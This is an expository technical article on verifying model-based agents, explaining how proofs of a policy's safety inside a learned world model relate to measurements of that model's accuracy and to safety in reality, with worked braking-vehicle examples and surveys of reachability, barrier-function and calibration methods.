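# Verifying a learned world model versus verifying the policy that acts on it

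## The parts of a model-based agent and what can be verified

A model-based agent chooses its actions with the help of a learned model of its surroundings. This world model, or learned dynamics model, predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action, and a policy picks the action. Engineers train the world model on recordings of past actions and their results. Robot arms, driving systems and game-playing programs use this design. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from control theory, where engineers have long used a model of a machine to design its controller, then run the controller on the machine itself.

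Verification means establishing, by proof or measurement, that an agent meets a stated requirement. People usually want to know whether a model-based agent is safe in the real environment, which is a separate claim from the correctness of its policy or world model and needs its own argument. An engineer can prove that the policy never causes a crash according to the world model, but that proof may not hold in the real environment if the model is wrong. The policy can also do something dangerous even when the world model predicts accurately.

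### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle drives straight at a wall at 12 m/s. Its *state*, the facts that a prediction starts from, is its distance to the wall and its speed. Its possible *actions* are to brake or not to brake. Its world model, learned from drives on dry road, predicts that full braking slows the vehicle by 6 m/s every second. Its *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, is to brake fully once the wall is 13 m away. At a constant deceleration, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 144 / 12 = 12 m. The model therefore predicts that the vehicle will stop 1 m from the wall, two seconds after it starts braking.

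The policy reads the state and acts, the action changes the state, and the policy reads the new state. A policy and an environment running together like this form a *closed loop*. The same policy can run in two such loops, one with the real vehicle and road, and the other with the world model in their place. Some agents add a shield, which blocks actions judged unsafe and is also part of the loop. The *model error* is the difference between the model's prediction and what the real environment does.

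A *specification* is a precise statement of which behaviour counts as safe. For the vehicle, the specification is that its distance to the wall stays above zero. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) describe a richer and very common kind called "reach-while-avoid", in which the system must reach a target region without touching any obstacle on the way. They also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from synthesis, which constructs a policy that meets it by design.

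Real outcomes are often less certain than the vehicle's. The standard model of such a world is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The vehicle's model is the special case in which one next state has probability 1. For an MDP, the verifier usually computes the probability of meeting the specification, or a bound on it, rather than a yes-or-no answer.

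A robot with cameras receives images instead of a two-number state, and an object may hide the hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, therefore defines a world model in two steps. The model builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions, then predicts how that state will change under a further action. Researchers call the internal state a *latent* when it is a compressed encoding of the observations. Compression can discard information needed for safety, because two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. The vehicle has a simple version of this problem, since its state omits the road surface.

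### Three uses of a world model

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a world model enters a decision, and model error does its damage differently in each.

The agent can plan with the model at run time. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes world models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. The operator gives the robot a picture of the desired end result. At every time step, a search procedure rolls the model forward under different action sequences and looks for the one whose final predicted latent is closest to the goal picture's latent. The search and the model together form the policy here, so changing the model changes the behaviour even if the search stays the same. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after a grasp and dropped the object, while larger models kept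 it closed. The search scores only the last predicted latent and doesn't penalise anything that happens on the way. A requirement such as "never touch the person" therefore needs its own term or check.

Developers can instead train a policy on the model's imagined trajectories. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this for the video game Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4. They trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, trained the policy to imitate the recordings, and then improved it by trial and error on trajectories that the model generated. The policy did not play the actual game until the evaluation, when it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. This task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had completed it by learning from recordings alone. Dreamer 4's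 policy and world model share one network but remain separable. The policy receives the model's internal activity as input, but the task can influence the model's predictions only through the policy's actions. In general, a policy trained on imagined trajectories may not need the model once it is deployed, but it can keep any biases it learned in training.

The third use is to test a policy inside the model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted a Google DeepMind video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see. They ran eight policies in it for eight seconds at a time and compared the outcomes with real trials. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones and objects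 sometimes appeared from nowhere. The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, one policy moved the gripper into contact with a simulated human hand, and the team then reproduced this on a real robot with props.

Waymo (2026) uses a learned world model in the same way for its driving system. The model generates camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and for versions of real drives in which the car takes a different action. Some of these predictions are hard to check because Waymo's fleet has never observed the situation, so the company has no drive of its own to compare them with.

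One model can serve all three purposes. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their world model on five tasks with a real robot arm. Imagining four candidate action sequences and executing the best raised the success rate by 14%. Training the policy on imagined segments raised it by 38%. Success rates judged inside the model, after some extra training on the tasks, correlated with real ones at 0.87. For this comparison they replayed recorded action sequences in the model, so the policy never reacted to a predicted image. This open-loop replay tests the model more than the policy. Choromanski and colleagues ran a closed loop, in which the policy reacts to the model's predictions.

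Correlations and rankings help a developer choose between policies, but they are averages and reveal little about how wrong the model is in the one state where a person's hand is on the table. Jain and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions may lead to risky decisions, and they call for safeguards against exploiting the model's errors.

### Three claims: P, M and C

Let *x* be a state, *a* an action and π the policy. Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the next state in the real environment and *g*(*x*, *a*) the next state that the world model predicts. Three different claims can be stated in this notation, and the strength of each depends mostly on what its "for every" covers.

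- **P: the policy is safe in the learned model.** For every starting state in a stated set, and for every step up to a stated horizon, the loop *x*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) stays within the safe states.
- **M: the learned model is close to reality.** For every pair (*x*, *a*) in a stated set *D* of states and actions, the error ‖*f*(*x*, *a*) − *g*(*x*, *a*)‖ is at most ε.
- **C: the policy is safe in reality.** For every starting state in the stated set, and for every step up to the horizon, the loop *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) stays within the safe states.

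An engineer can settle P by computation, without using the real machine, because P does not contain *f*. M contains *f*, so checking it requires measurements, but it involves neither the policy nor safety. C is the claim the passenger cares about, and it does not involve the world model.

For the braking vehicle, P is the result of the arithmetic above, that the vehicle stops 1 m short. M would be the claim that under full braking on a dry road, at speeds up to 12 m/s, the real deceleration differs from 6 m/s² by no more than a stated amount. C concerns the real vehicle on whatever road it is on, including a wet road, where the same brakes slow it less and no one has checked M.

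C follows from P and M together if the proof of P leaves enough margin. Suppose the proof covers not just the model's own prediction but every deviation from it of size up to ε at every step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) + *d*ₜ, for every *d*ₜ with ‖*d*ₜ‖ ≤ ε.

The first step of a real run lands at *f*(*x*₀, π(*x*₀)), which differs from the model's prediction by at most ε, provided that *D* contains the pair (*x*₀, π(*x*₀)). The real next state is therefore one of the states included in the proof. The same reasoning applies to each later step up to the horizon, starting from the state the run actually reached. Every real run is therefore one of the runs proved safe.

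The margin also allows the condition on *D* to be checked without knowing beforehand where the real run will go. The *reachable set* is all the states that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states within the given number of steps. It is computed for the model with every permitted deviation included. If *D* contains that set, paired with the actions that the policy takes there, the step-by-step argument also shows that the real run never leaves *D*. M therefore has to hold only where the policy can go, and a new policy may go elsewhere and need M on a different set.

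Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, applied this argument to hardware. They define the gap between simulation and reality as an upper bound on the model's error over all states and inputs that the model covers, which is M with its full quantifier. No finite set of measurements can establish such a bound without further assumptions. They therefore drew *N* random pairs of state and input, took the largest error they saw, and proved a weaker guarantee. With confidence 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, a fresh draw from the same distribution stays within that error with probability at least 1 − *p*. It takes 459 draws for both the confidence and the probability to reach 99%.

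They then added a random disturbance of that size to the model and checked the controller against the disturbed version, again by sampling. The model was a simple unicycle, which represented a four-legged robot in one experiment and small wheeled robots in another. The controllers worked on both platforms without further tuning. The guarantee is narrower than M as written above, because it replaces "for every" with "for 99% of draws from this distribution" and applies one step at a time. It does not cover a policy that spends its time where the distribution rarely samples.

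### Why neither P nor M is enough

A proof that leaves no margin for model error may not hold in another environment, even a simulated one. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) gives an example in which the physics simulator PyBullet stands in for the real system. In PyBullet, a controller designed on the mathematical model alone let one state variable leave its permitted range, while a controller designed on the model plus an error bound kept it within range.

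A margin helps only if M is true. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) revisits an earlier controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The controller's margin came from an error bound that assumed a simulator without randomness. The simulator did have randomness, and 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position ended in a collision. The paper proposes a replacement that accounts for the randomness and lets the bound vary with state and input, so the margin needs to be wide only where the model is poor.

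Verifying M alone is not enough, for the simpler reason that a policy can be unsafe even when the model is accurate. If the policy brakes 5 m from the wall on the dry road, where M is right, M correctly predicts that the vehicle will hit the wall at about 9 m/s. Wang and colleagues make the general point that measurements of prediction quality can locate a defect but do not establish how it affects the agent's decisions.

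The implication also holds in only one direction. C can be true while P is false, because a model may predict worse results than the policy actually gets, as the simulator of Choromanski and colleagues did for success rates. A crash in the model is therefore a reason to test the policy on the real system, which is why the hardware check with props mattered.

How firmly we can establish P depends on the policy and the model. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) contrasts formal verification with testing in simulation. Formal verification can give rigorous guarantees over a whole set of states, but the network's architecture and the complexity of that set often limit where it applies. Testing in simulation can handle larger and less regular systems, but its conclusions depend on which conditions the tester sampled. The video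 models above would be very hard to verify formally. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should instead learn models that come with a symbolic abstraction suited to formal reasoning. This is more a research programme than a result, though the paper cites earlier work in which the abstraction's error can be measured.

M is probably the harder claim to verify. Samari and colleagues report that the mismatch between a model identified from data and the true system remains difficult to quantify, and that methods for nonlinear systems still have notable limitations. Their survey concentrates on methods that establish C directly from recorded data, without a world model. These methods don't need M, but they need some other basis for extending conclusions from recorded runs to unrecorded ones, such as a known limit on how sharply the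 system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states.

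## Proving a policy safe against a given model

P, the claim that the policy is safe in the learned model, is hard to prove because there are usually infinitely many starting states. Simulating from one state at a time can find a crash but can't rule one out, so a proof has to handle whole sets of states at once.

### Proofs about the policy alone

Some proofs leave out the world model and show only that the policy network never outputs a forbidden action for any input in a given region. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from aircraft collision avoidance, where an earlier team proved that a network always issues an alert when another aircraft is directly ahead.

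To prove that a policy network never chooses a forbidden action for any input in a given box, a verifier bounds the network's output over the whole box. Most of the network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which are easy to bound. The nonlinear functions between the sums are harder. The function is often the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. It then combines the lines across all the layers into a linear bound on the output that holds for every input in the box. If the bound excludes the forbidden action, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half, because straight lines fit a curve more closely over a shorter range.

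In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how one leading verifier does this for tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor. The verifier also searches for counterexamples, so it can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that time ran out. A timeout is always possible because the number of boxes can grow exponentially in the worst case.

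A proof of this kind does not cover the consequences of the policy's actions. Suppose the braking policy from the first section is a neural network, and a verifier proves that it brakes fully at every distance up to 13 m and every speed up to 12 m/s. Consider a vehicle that starts 13 m from the wall at 12 m/s. If full braking slows it by 6 m/s every second, it stops 1 m from the wall. If full braking slows it by only 5 m/s every second, it needs 14.4 m to stop and hits the wall at about 3.7 m/s. The proof is valid in both cases. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls these methods "step-wise" and notes that they have mature tools but cannot analyze the closed loop or long-term effects. Katz and colleagues add that a human designer has to choose which outputs to forbid, and that a principled choice requires a model of what the outputs do.

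### Reachability: following the loop for K steps

Reachability analysis combines the policy π with the model *g*, so that one step of the closed loop in the model is *G*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, π(*x*)). If *g* is also a neural network, or a formula made of operations the verifier supports, then *G* is a larger function of the same type, and the verifier can bound it the same way it bounds π.

1. Take the set of starting states, *X*₀.
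2. Compute a box *X*₁ that contains *G*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*₀.
3. Compute *X*₂ from *X*₁ in the same way, and continue up to *X*ₖ for the chosen number of steps *K*.
4. Check that none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states.

Each box contains the true reachable set for its step, and usually some other states as well. If no box contains an unsafe state, no run of the model from *X*₀ reaches one within *K* steps. If a box overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the loop never enters.

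The extra room tends to grow with *K*. For example, suppose a loop only rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is an upright square. After one step the true set is the same square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners that no run can reach, so the new box must be √2 times wider still. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times too wide. The growth comes entirely from describing each set as a box, which discards the relation between its coordinates, since the system itself is neither unstable nor uncertain.

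An engineer can avoid this by bounding all *K* steps as a single function, but that function is a network *K* times as deep. Bounding it takes more memory, and for a fixed number of splits, the bounds loosen with depth. Practical tools therefore compromise by bounding several steps jointly before forming a new box, carrying linear relations between variables from one step to the next, or splitting the starting set into many small pieces.

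### Training a policy so that the proof succeeds

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) made verification part of training. As far as they knew, theirs was the first method to learn neural-network policies that are proven safe for *K* steps in systems whose dynamics are also a neural network, while still pursuing high reward.

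Their method trains the policy on a curriculum in which it first has to be provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. At each stage the verifier computes the reachable boxes, and training penalises any overlap between a box and the unsafe region. The boxes' bounds are differentiable, so the training algorithm can adjust the policy to shrink the overlap directly. A policy can become unsafe at step 5 while learning to be safe at step 20, so a buffer stores regions of starting states that came close to failing at earlier stages.

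The policy may still not be proven safe from some starting states. The method groups these states by the type of violation and fine-tunes a separate copy of the policy for each group. At run time, the system looks up which copy was proven safe from its starting state. This mattered most in the hardest task, where a single policy was proven safe from only 74.7% of the starting regions.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with five existing safe reinforcement learning methods on five simulated control tasks. The table shows how many steps the verifier could prove safe from every starting state.

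| Task | State variables | Units in each of the model's two hidden layers | Verified steps, Wu and colleagues | Verified steps, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

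These horizons are short in real time. The drone models advance by 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps is one second of flight and 15 steps is 0.3 seconds. Full episodes lasted 500 steps, and the evidence of safety beyond the verified horizon comes from sampling. The new policies had no violations in any of the five tasks when run from 10 million sampled starting states.

The baselines' safety proofs covered few steps partly because their policies were hard to verify. In lane following, all five baselines had proofs for only seven or eight steps, yet at least 99.9% of sampled runs were safe for the whole episode. In the three-dimensional drone task, the baselines were unsafe, and the best of them failed from more than 11% of starting states. Training for provability also lowered the average reward in lane following, to 214 against 383 for the best baseline. The rewards were closer in the other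 four tasks.

Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the transition function is a ReLU network known to the verifier. In the notation of the first section, they assume *g* = *f*. Their experiments use the small networks in the table to approximate standard equations for cars and drones. The proof does not account for the difference between the equations and the network, or between the equations and a real drone. It therefore proves P, which establishes C, the claim about reality, only if the model error is exactly zero. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) relaxes the assumption by adding error sets estimated from data to a similar *K*-step calculation, but its guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

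### Barrier functions: a proof without a horizon

A reachability proof covers steps only up to *K*. A barrier function can cover all future steps without following any trajectory. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) states three conditions for a system in continuous time. For a loop that moves in steps, with *G* as before, the corresponding conditions on a function *B* of the state are as follows.

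1. *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every starting state *x*.
2. *B*(*x*) < 0 for every unsafe state *x*.
3. *B*(*G*(*x*)) ≥ (1 − κ)*B*(*x*) for every *x* with *B*(*x*) ≥ 0, where κ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

We can prove by induction that these conditions suffice. The first condition gives *B*(*x*₀) ≥ 0. If *B*(*x*ₜ) ≥ 0 at some step, the third condition gives *B*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ)*B*(*x*ₜ) ≥ 0. So *B* is non-negative at every step of the run. The second condition says that *B* is negative at every unsafe state, so the run never reaches one.

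The braking vehicle has a simple barrier function. Let *d* be its distance to the wall and *v* its speed, and consider distances of 13 m or less, where the policy always brakes. Define

*B*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − *v*²/12 − 0.5.

The term *v*²/12 is the model's predicted stopping distance, so *B* is the predicted final gap minus half a metre. At 13 m and any speed up to 12 m/s, *B* is at least 0.5, which satisfies the first condition. At the wall, where *d* is zero, *B* is at most −0.5, which satisfies the second. While the vehicle brakes, each metre it travels reduces both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by a metre, so *B* stays constant and the third condition holds. The vehicle therefore never reaches the wall in the model, and proving this doesn't require calculating a trajectory. The 12 in the formula is twice the model's deceleration. If the real deceleration is lower, *B* falls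 during braking and the third condition fails, so a barrier needs a margin against model error.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage of certificate functions as replacing a condition on whole trajectories with one that a verifier can check point by point. In continuous time, the idea rests on Nagumo's theorem. Roughly, a system cannot leave a set if its motion everywhere on the boundary is directed inward or along the boundary.

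For systems more complicated than a braking car, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the barrier *B*, sometimes together with the policy. A verifier looks for states that violate the barrier conditions, the training algorithm adds those states to its data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out. Failing to find a barrier does not prove the loop unsafe, because the candidate functions may have been poor.

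Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a related technique, gives more information about failure. For each state, it computes how close the system must come to the unsafe region even under the best possible control. A negative value means that no policy could have avoided failure from that state. Wang, Cohen and colleagues recommend its numerical form for systems with few state variables and an explicit formula for the dynamics. For systems with more state variables, they favour learned approximations, which must themselves be verified.

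Checking a barrier also takes a lot of computation, because the third condition must hold at every state where *B* is non-negative, including states that the policy would rarely visit. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that a grid check needs about (*L*/*c*)ⁿ test points, where the functions involved change by at most *L* per unit of distance, *c* is the required precision, and the state space has *n* dimensions, each of length 1. If *L*/*c* is 100, that is 10,000 points for two state variables and 10²⁴ for the twelve state variables of a drone moving in three dimensions.

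Verifiers based on linear bounds do better than a uniform grid because they can rule out large regions in a single calculation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two bottlenecks, the size of the barrier network and the number of state variables. Earlier methods often used solvers that reason about the exact nonlinear conditions, and these solvers slow down badly as the network grows. The new method also bounds the network's gradient with linear functions, because in continuous time the third condition concerns the rate at which *B* changes. It then refines the bounds only where they are inconclusive. It can verify larger networks than the exact solvers could and, unlike earlier methods of its type, isn't restricted to ReLUs, but the number of state variables still limits it.

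Wu and colleagues chose reachability because they considered barrier-style proofs extremely hard to obtain for all but the simplest dynamics, though they concede that their own guarantee is clearly weaker. A proof that covers a drone's whole flight across a room may be enough, but a one-second proof for a machine that runs all day leaves most of the risk uncovered unless the proof is renewed.

### Proving a bound on the probability of failure

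Both methods so far give a yes-or-no answer, which suits a model without randomness. If the model contains random disturbances, there is often some very unlikely sequence of them that leads to a crash, and ordinary reachability analysis then classifies the unsafe state as reachable however small its probability. For an MDP, it is more useful to compute the probability of ever entering the unsafe set.

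When the number of states is finite, model checking computes that probability by a recursion. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of eventual failure from state *s*. Then *p*(*s*) = 1 for every unsafe state, and for every other state

*p*(*s*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *p*(*s*′),

where *T* gives the probability of moving to *s*′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. The algorithm starts with zero everywhere outside the unsafe set and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

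A neural-network policy usually reads continuous quantities such as height and speed, so there are infinitely many states. Katz and colleagues divide these states into cells and make every approximation pessimistic. A network verifier first finds every action the policy might choose somewhere in a cell, and the calculation assumes the most dangerous one. Each random outcome may lead to several neighbouring cells, and the calculation assumes the worst of those. This gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure in the model.

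They applied this to an open-source system that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. The policy consists of networks with five hidden layers of 25 units, which choose among nine advisories such as "do not climb". Failure means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. In the model, pilots respond with a short delay and, after an alert, accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. If an encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, the probability of failure is below 0.0605 from every starting state the model covers. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

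Pessimism can easily make such a bound useless. In a simplified version of the problem, the first calculation gave a bound of 1, which holds for any policy. Splitting the cells where the estimates varied most reduced the bound to 0.0268 but raised the number of cells from 340,000 to 12 million. In the full problem, the bounds that Katz and colleagues compared with simulation were fairly close to the simulated failure rates. Splitting cells cannot test the 20% figure, which is part of the model. If real pilots err more often, the proof remains correct but the bound may not apply to them.

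### How far the proofs now reach

Since 2024, verification has mainly improved in speed and in the number of state variables it can handle. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) carry linear relations between variables through both the policy and the dynamics, and run the whole calculation on a graphics processor. For six coupled drones with 72 state variables in total, they computed reachable sets over 100 steps (two seconds of flight) in about 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Samples can miss extreme states, so the true excess is probably somewhat smaller.

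The swarm test had far more variables than the 12 that Wu and colleagues handled, but the tasks differ. The swarm test measured how quickly the sets could be computed and how tight they were, starting from a small disturbance around a known state. Wu and colleagues had to prove that a learned policy would avoid obstacles from any starting point in a fairly large region. Tightness depends on the system as well as the number of variables. For a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand's position was about twice the sampled range, and cutting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this to about one and a half times.

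Long horizons remain difficult. Shen and Chou extended their single-drone calculations to five times the original length. For a learned model that moves in discrete steps, the volume of the computed set grew only from 1.3 to 1.9 times the sampled volume. For a neural-network controller acting on continuous dynamics, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the infinite cases to 24%.

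The calculation is now fast enough to use while a robot operates. Shen and Chou's planner proposes many action sequences, computes a reachable set for each and penalises those that might enter a forbidden region. On a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, it replanned about ten times a second. They report this trial only qualitatively and state that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics.

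Shen and Chou also train the world model itself to produce small reachable sets, much as Wu and colleagues trained the policy. This made the model's predictions only slightly less accurate, but it makes P easier to prove by changing the model that P is about. A smoother model is easier to bound, but it may be less faithful if the real system changes abruptly, for instance when a gripper touches an object. They list contact among the problems that their method does not yet handle well.

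Network size is the widest remaining gap. Shen and Chou timed their method on a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units, or roughly 20,000 weights, while the 2024 experiments used two layers of at most 16 units. The largest camera-based robot world model from Zholus and colleagues has about 400,000 times as many weights as Shen and Chou's network. Katz and colleagues say that their cell-based method will not scale to images, and every closed-loop proof described here starts from a short list of physical quantities such as position and speed.

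## Checking the learned model on its own

The proofs in the previous section took the model *g* as given. An engineer has to use real data to check M, the claim that the model is close to reality, but can then reuse the result for any policy that stays within the states and actions checked. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) likewise argue that since robots have many tasks and policies but only one physical world, a single model could in principle serve them all.

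In practice, developers measure the model's error on samples, and a good score on a sample can hide errors that matter for safety.

### What developers measure

The simplest measure is the one-step error. The developer gives the model the state and action from each recorded transition held out of training, then averages the distance between the predicted and recorded next states. M requires a bound on the largest error, which an average doesn't provide. If a model is exact on 99% of the test transitions and wrong by a metre on the other 1%, its average error is one centimetre.

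For models that predict video, even the distance is hard to define. Quevedo and colleagues compared generated and real frames pixel by pixel. This measure and two common alternatives each correlated at only about 0.4 with people's judgements of whether the generated video matched the real one. In one failure case, an orange disappears while the robot is handling it, which changes few pixels but decides whether the task succeeds.

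Small errors also build up when the model runs on its own predictions. Suppose the model predicts that the braking vehicle slows by 6 m/s every second, but it actually slows by 5.7. Each 0.1-second step adds only 0.03 m/s of error to the predicted speed, but the vehicle needs 12.6 m to stop instead of 12 m, which uses up more than half of the predicted 1 m gap. A multi-step test detects this by feeding each prediction back into the model, usually while replaying a recorded sequence of actions, and comparing the result with the real run.

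Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, found that training for long runs can introduce a different error. Video models trained only on real frames drifted when they had to continue from their own imperfect ones, while models trained on their own frames stayed visually plausible but followed the robot's actions less closely. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied 324,000 generated segments from a competition with more than 100 teams. They chained the segments into full episodes, and annotators scored whether each episode reached the same outcome as the real one and whether its images stayed coherent. The scoring scale has a separate grade for videos that look stable throughout but show the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues concluded that following the actions consistently over a long run matters more for judging policies than short-term realism.

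Some models predict a region instead of a single next state. A model's 90% regions, for example, are calibrated if they contain the true next state 90% of the time. *Conformal calibration* can add such regions to any model. The developer computes the model's errors on held-out transitions and draws a region around each new prediction, just wide enough to cover 90% of those errors. The 90% guarantee assumes that the held-out and new transitions are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A new policy usually breaks this assumption because it visits different states and takes different actions.

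Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect on a published world model that predicts features of a robot arm's next camera image. They resampled 192 real transitions so that the calibration data favoured small arm movements and the test data favoured large ones, where the model's errors were larger. The model and the robot's physics stayed the same, but the 90% regions contained the true outcome only 55% of the time. Mittal and Gupta corrected this by giving each calibration transition, with state *x* and action *a*, the weight

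*w*(*x*, *a*) = [*d*new(*x*) / *d*old(*x*)] × [πnew(*a* | *x*) / πold(*a* | *x*)],

where *d* is how often a policy visits the state and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that it chooses the action there. The weights restored coverage to about 91%, but 500 calibration transitions then carried only as much information as 73 unweighted ones. Each new policy needs its own weights. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the formula divides by zero, because the data contain nothing about that action. The 90% is also an average over all predictions, so coverage can be much lower in a particular state.

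The missing actions are often the ones that lead to failure, because robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what any other action would do. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this by altering successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early. They ran the altered actions to find out which ones failed, then checked what the world model predicted. On one set of simulated household tasks, a released model predicted success for 79% of 484 failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about half the time, no better than chance.

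Further training on the altered runs reduced the false predictions of success to 30% and raised the ranking accuracy to 74%. However, the model then wrongly predicted failure for 38% of real successes, compared with 31% for a model that had the same amount of further training on ordinary data. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but this was because it predicted failure for almost everything, including 99% of successes. A developer therefore has to measure false predictions of failure as well as false predictions of success.

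Altered demonstrations were more useful as training data than ordinary failures from a policy's own runs. With equal numbers of failures per task, the model's average scores for success and failure differed by 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations and by 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. *PlayWorld* (2026) widens coverage in another way, by training its model on a robot's autonomous play instead of demonstrations.

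### The cost of a model that serves every policy

To find out how often one policy fails, an engineer can run it *n* times in the real environment and count the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the observed failure rate differs from the true one by η or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*η²). For an accuracy of η = 0.01 at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

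*n* ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

The formula does not depend on the number of states, so 18,400 episodes are enough whether the environment has ten states or infinitely many. The episodes must be independent and start from the same mix of conditions as real use. Ma and colleagues cite a robot study in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, 18,400 trials would take about 740 hours. An engineer who needs only an upper limit on the failure rate can sometimes stop much sooner, since 299 episodes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

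The result applies only to the policy that ran, so a retrained policy needs a new set of episodes. To test 1,000 policies with 95% confidence that every estimate is within ±0.01, the engineer needs about 53,000 episodes for each, or 53 million in total.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data a learner needs to build a model that can be used with any reward function. They consider an MDP with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, where the transition probabilities are unknown and may differ from step to step. The learner first explores without any reward. It is then given reward functions, each with values between 0 and 1 per step, and must find a good policy for each one without collecting more data. One of these reward functions can express a safety requirement, for example by giving a reward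 of 1 for ending the episode without having failed.

Their algorithm has four steps.

1. For each state and time step, learn policies that reach that state at that time as often as possible.
2. Run a random mixture of these policies and record the transitions.
3. Estimate every transition probability by counting.
4. For each reward function, plan in the estimated model.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every resulting policy has an expected total reward within η of the best possible, however many reward functions there are. The number of exploration episodes is at most

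*c* × [*H*⁵*S*²*A*ι / η² + *S*⁴*AH*⁷ι³ / η],

where *c* is a constant and ι = log(*SAH* / (δη)). The *S*²*A* term is the larger one when η is small enough. Later algorithms reviewed in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) have bounds with lower powers of *H* and no *S*⁴ term, but *S*²*A* remains. Jin and colleagues also proved that it has to, because in the worst case every algorithm needs on the order of *S*²*AH*²/η² episodes. Learning a good policy for one reward known in advance takes on the order of *SAH*²/η², so serving every reward costs a factor of *S* more.

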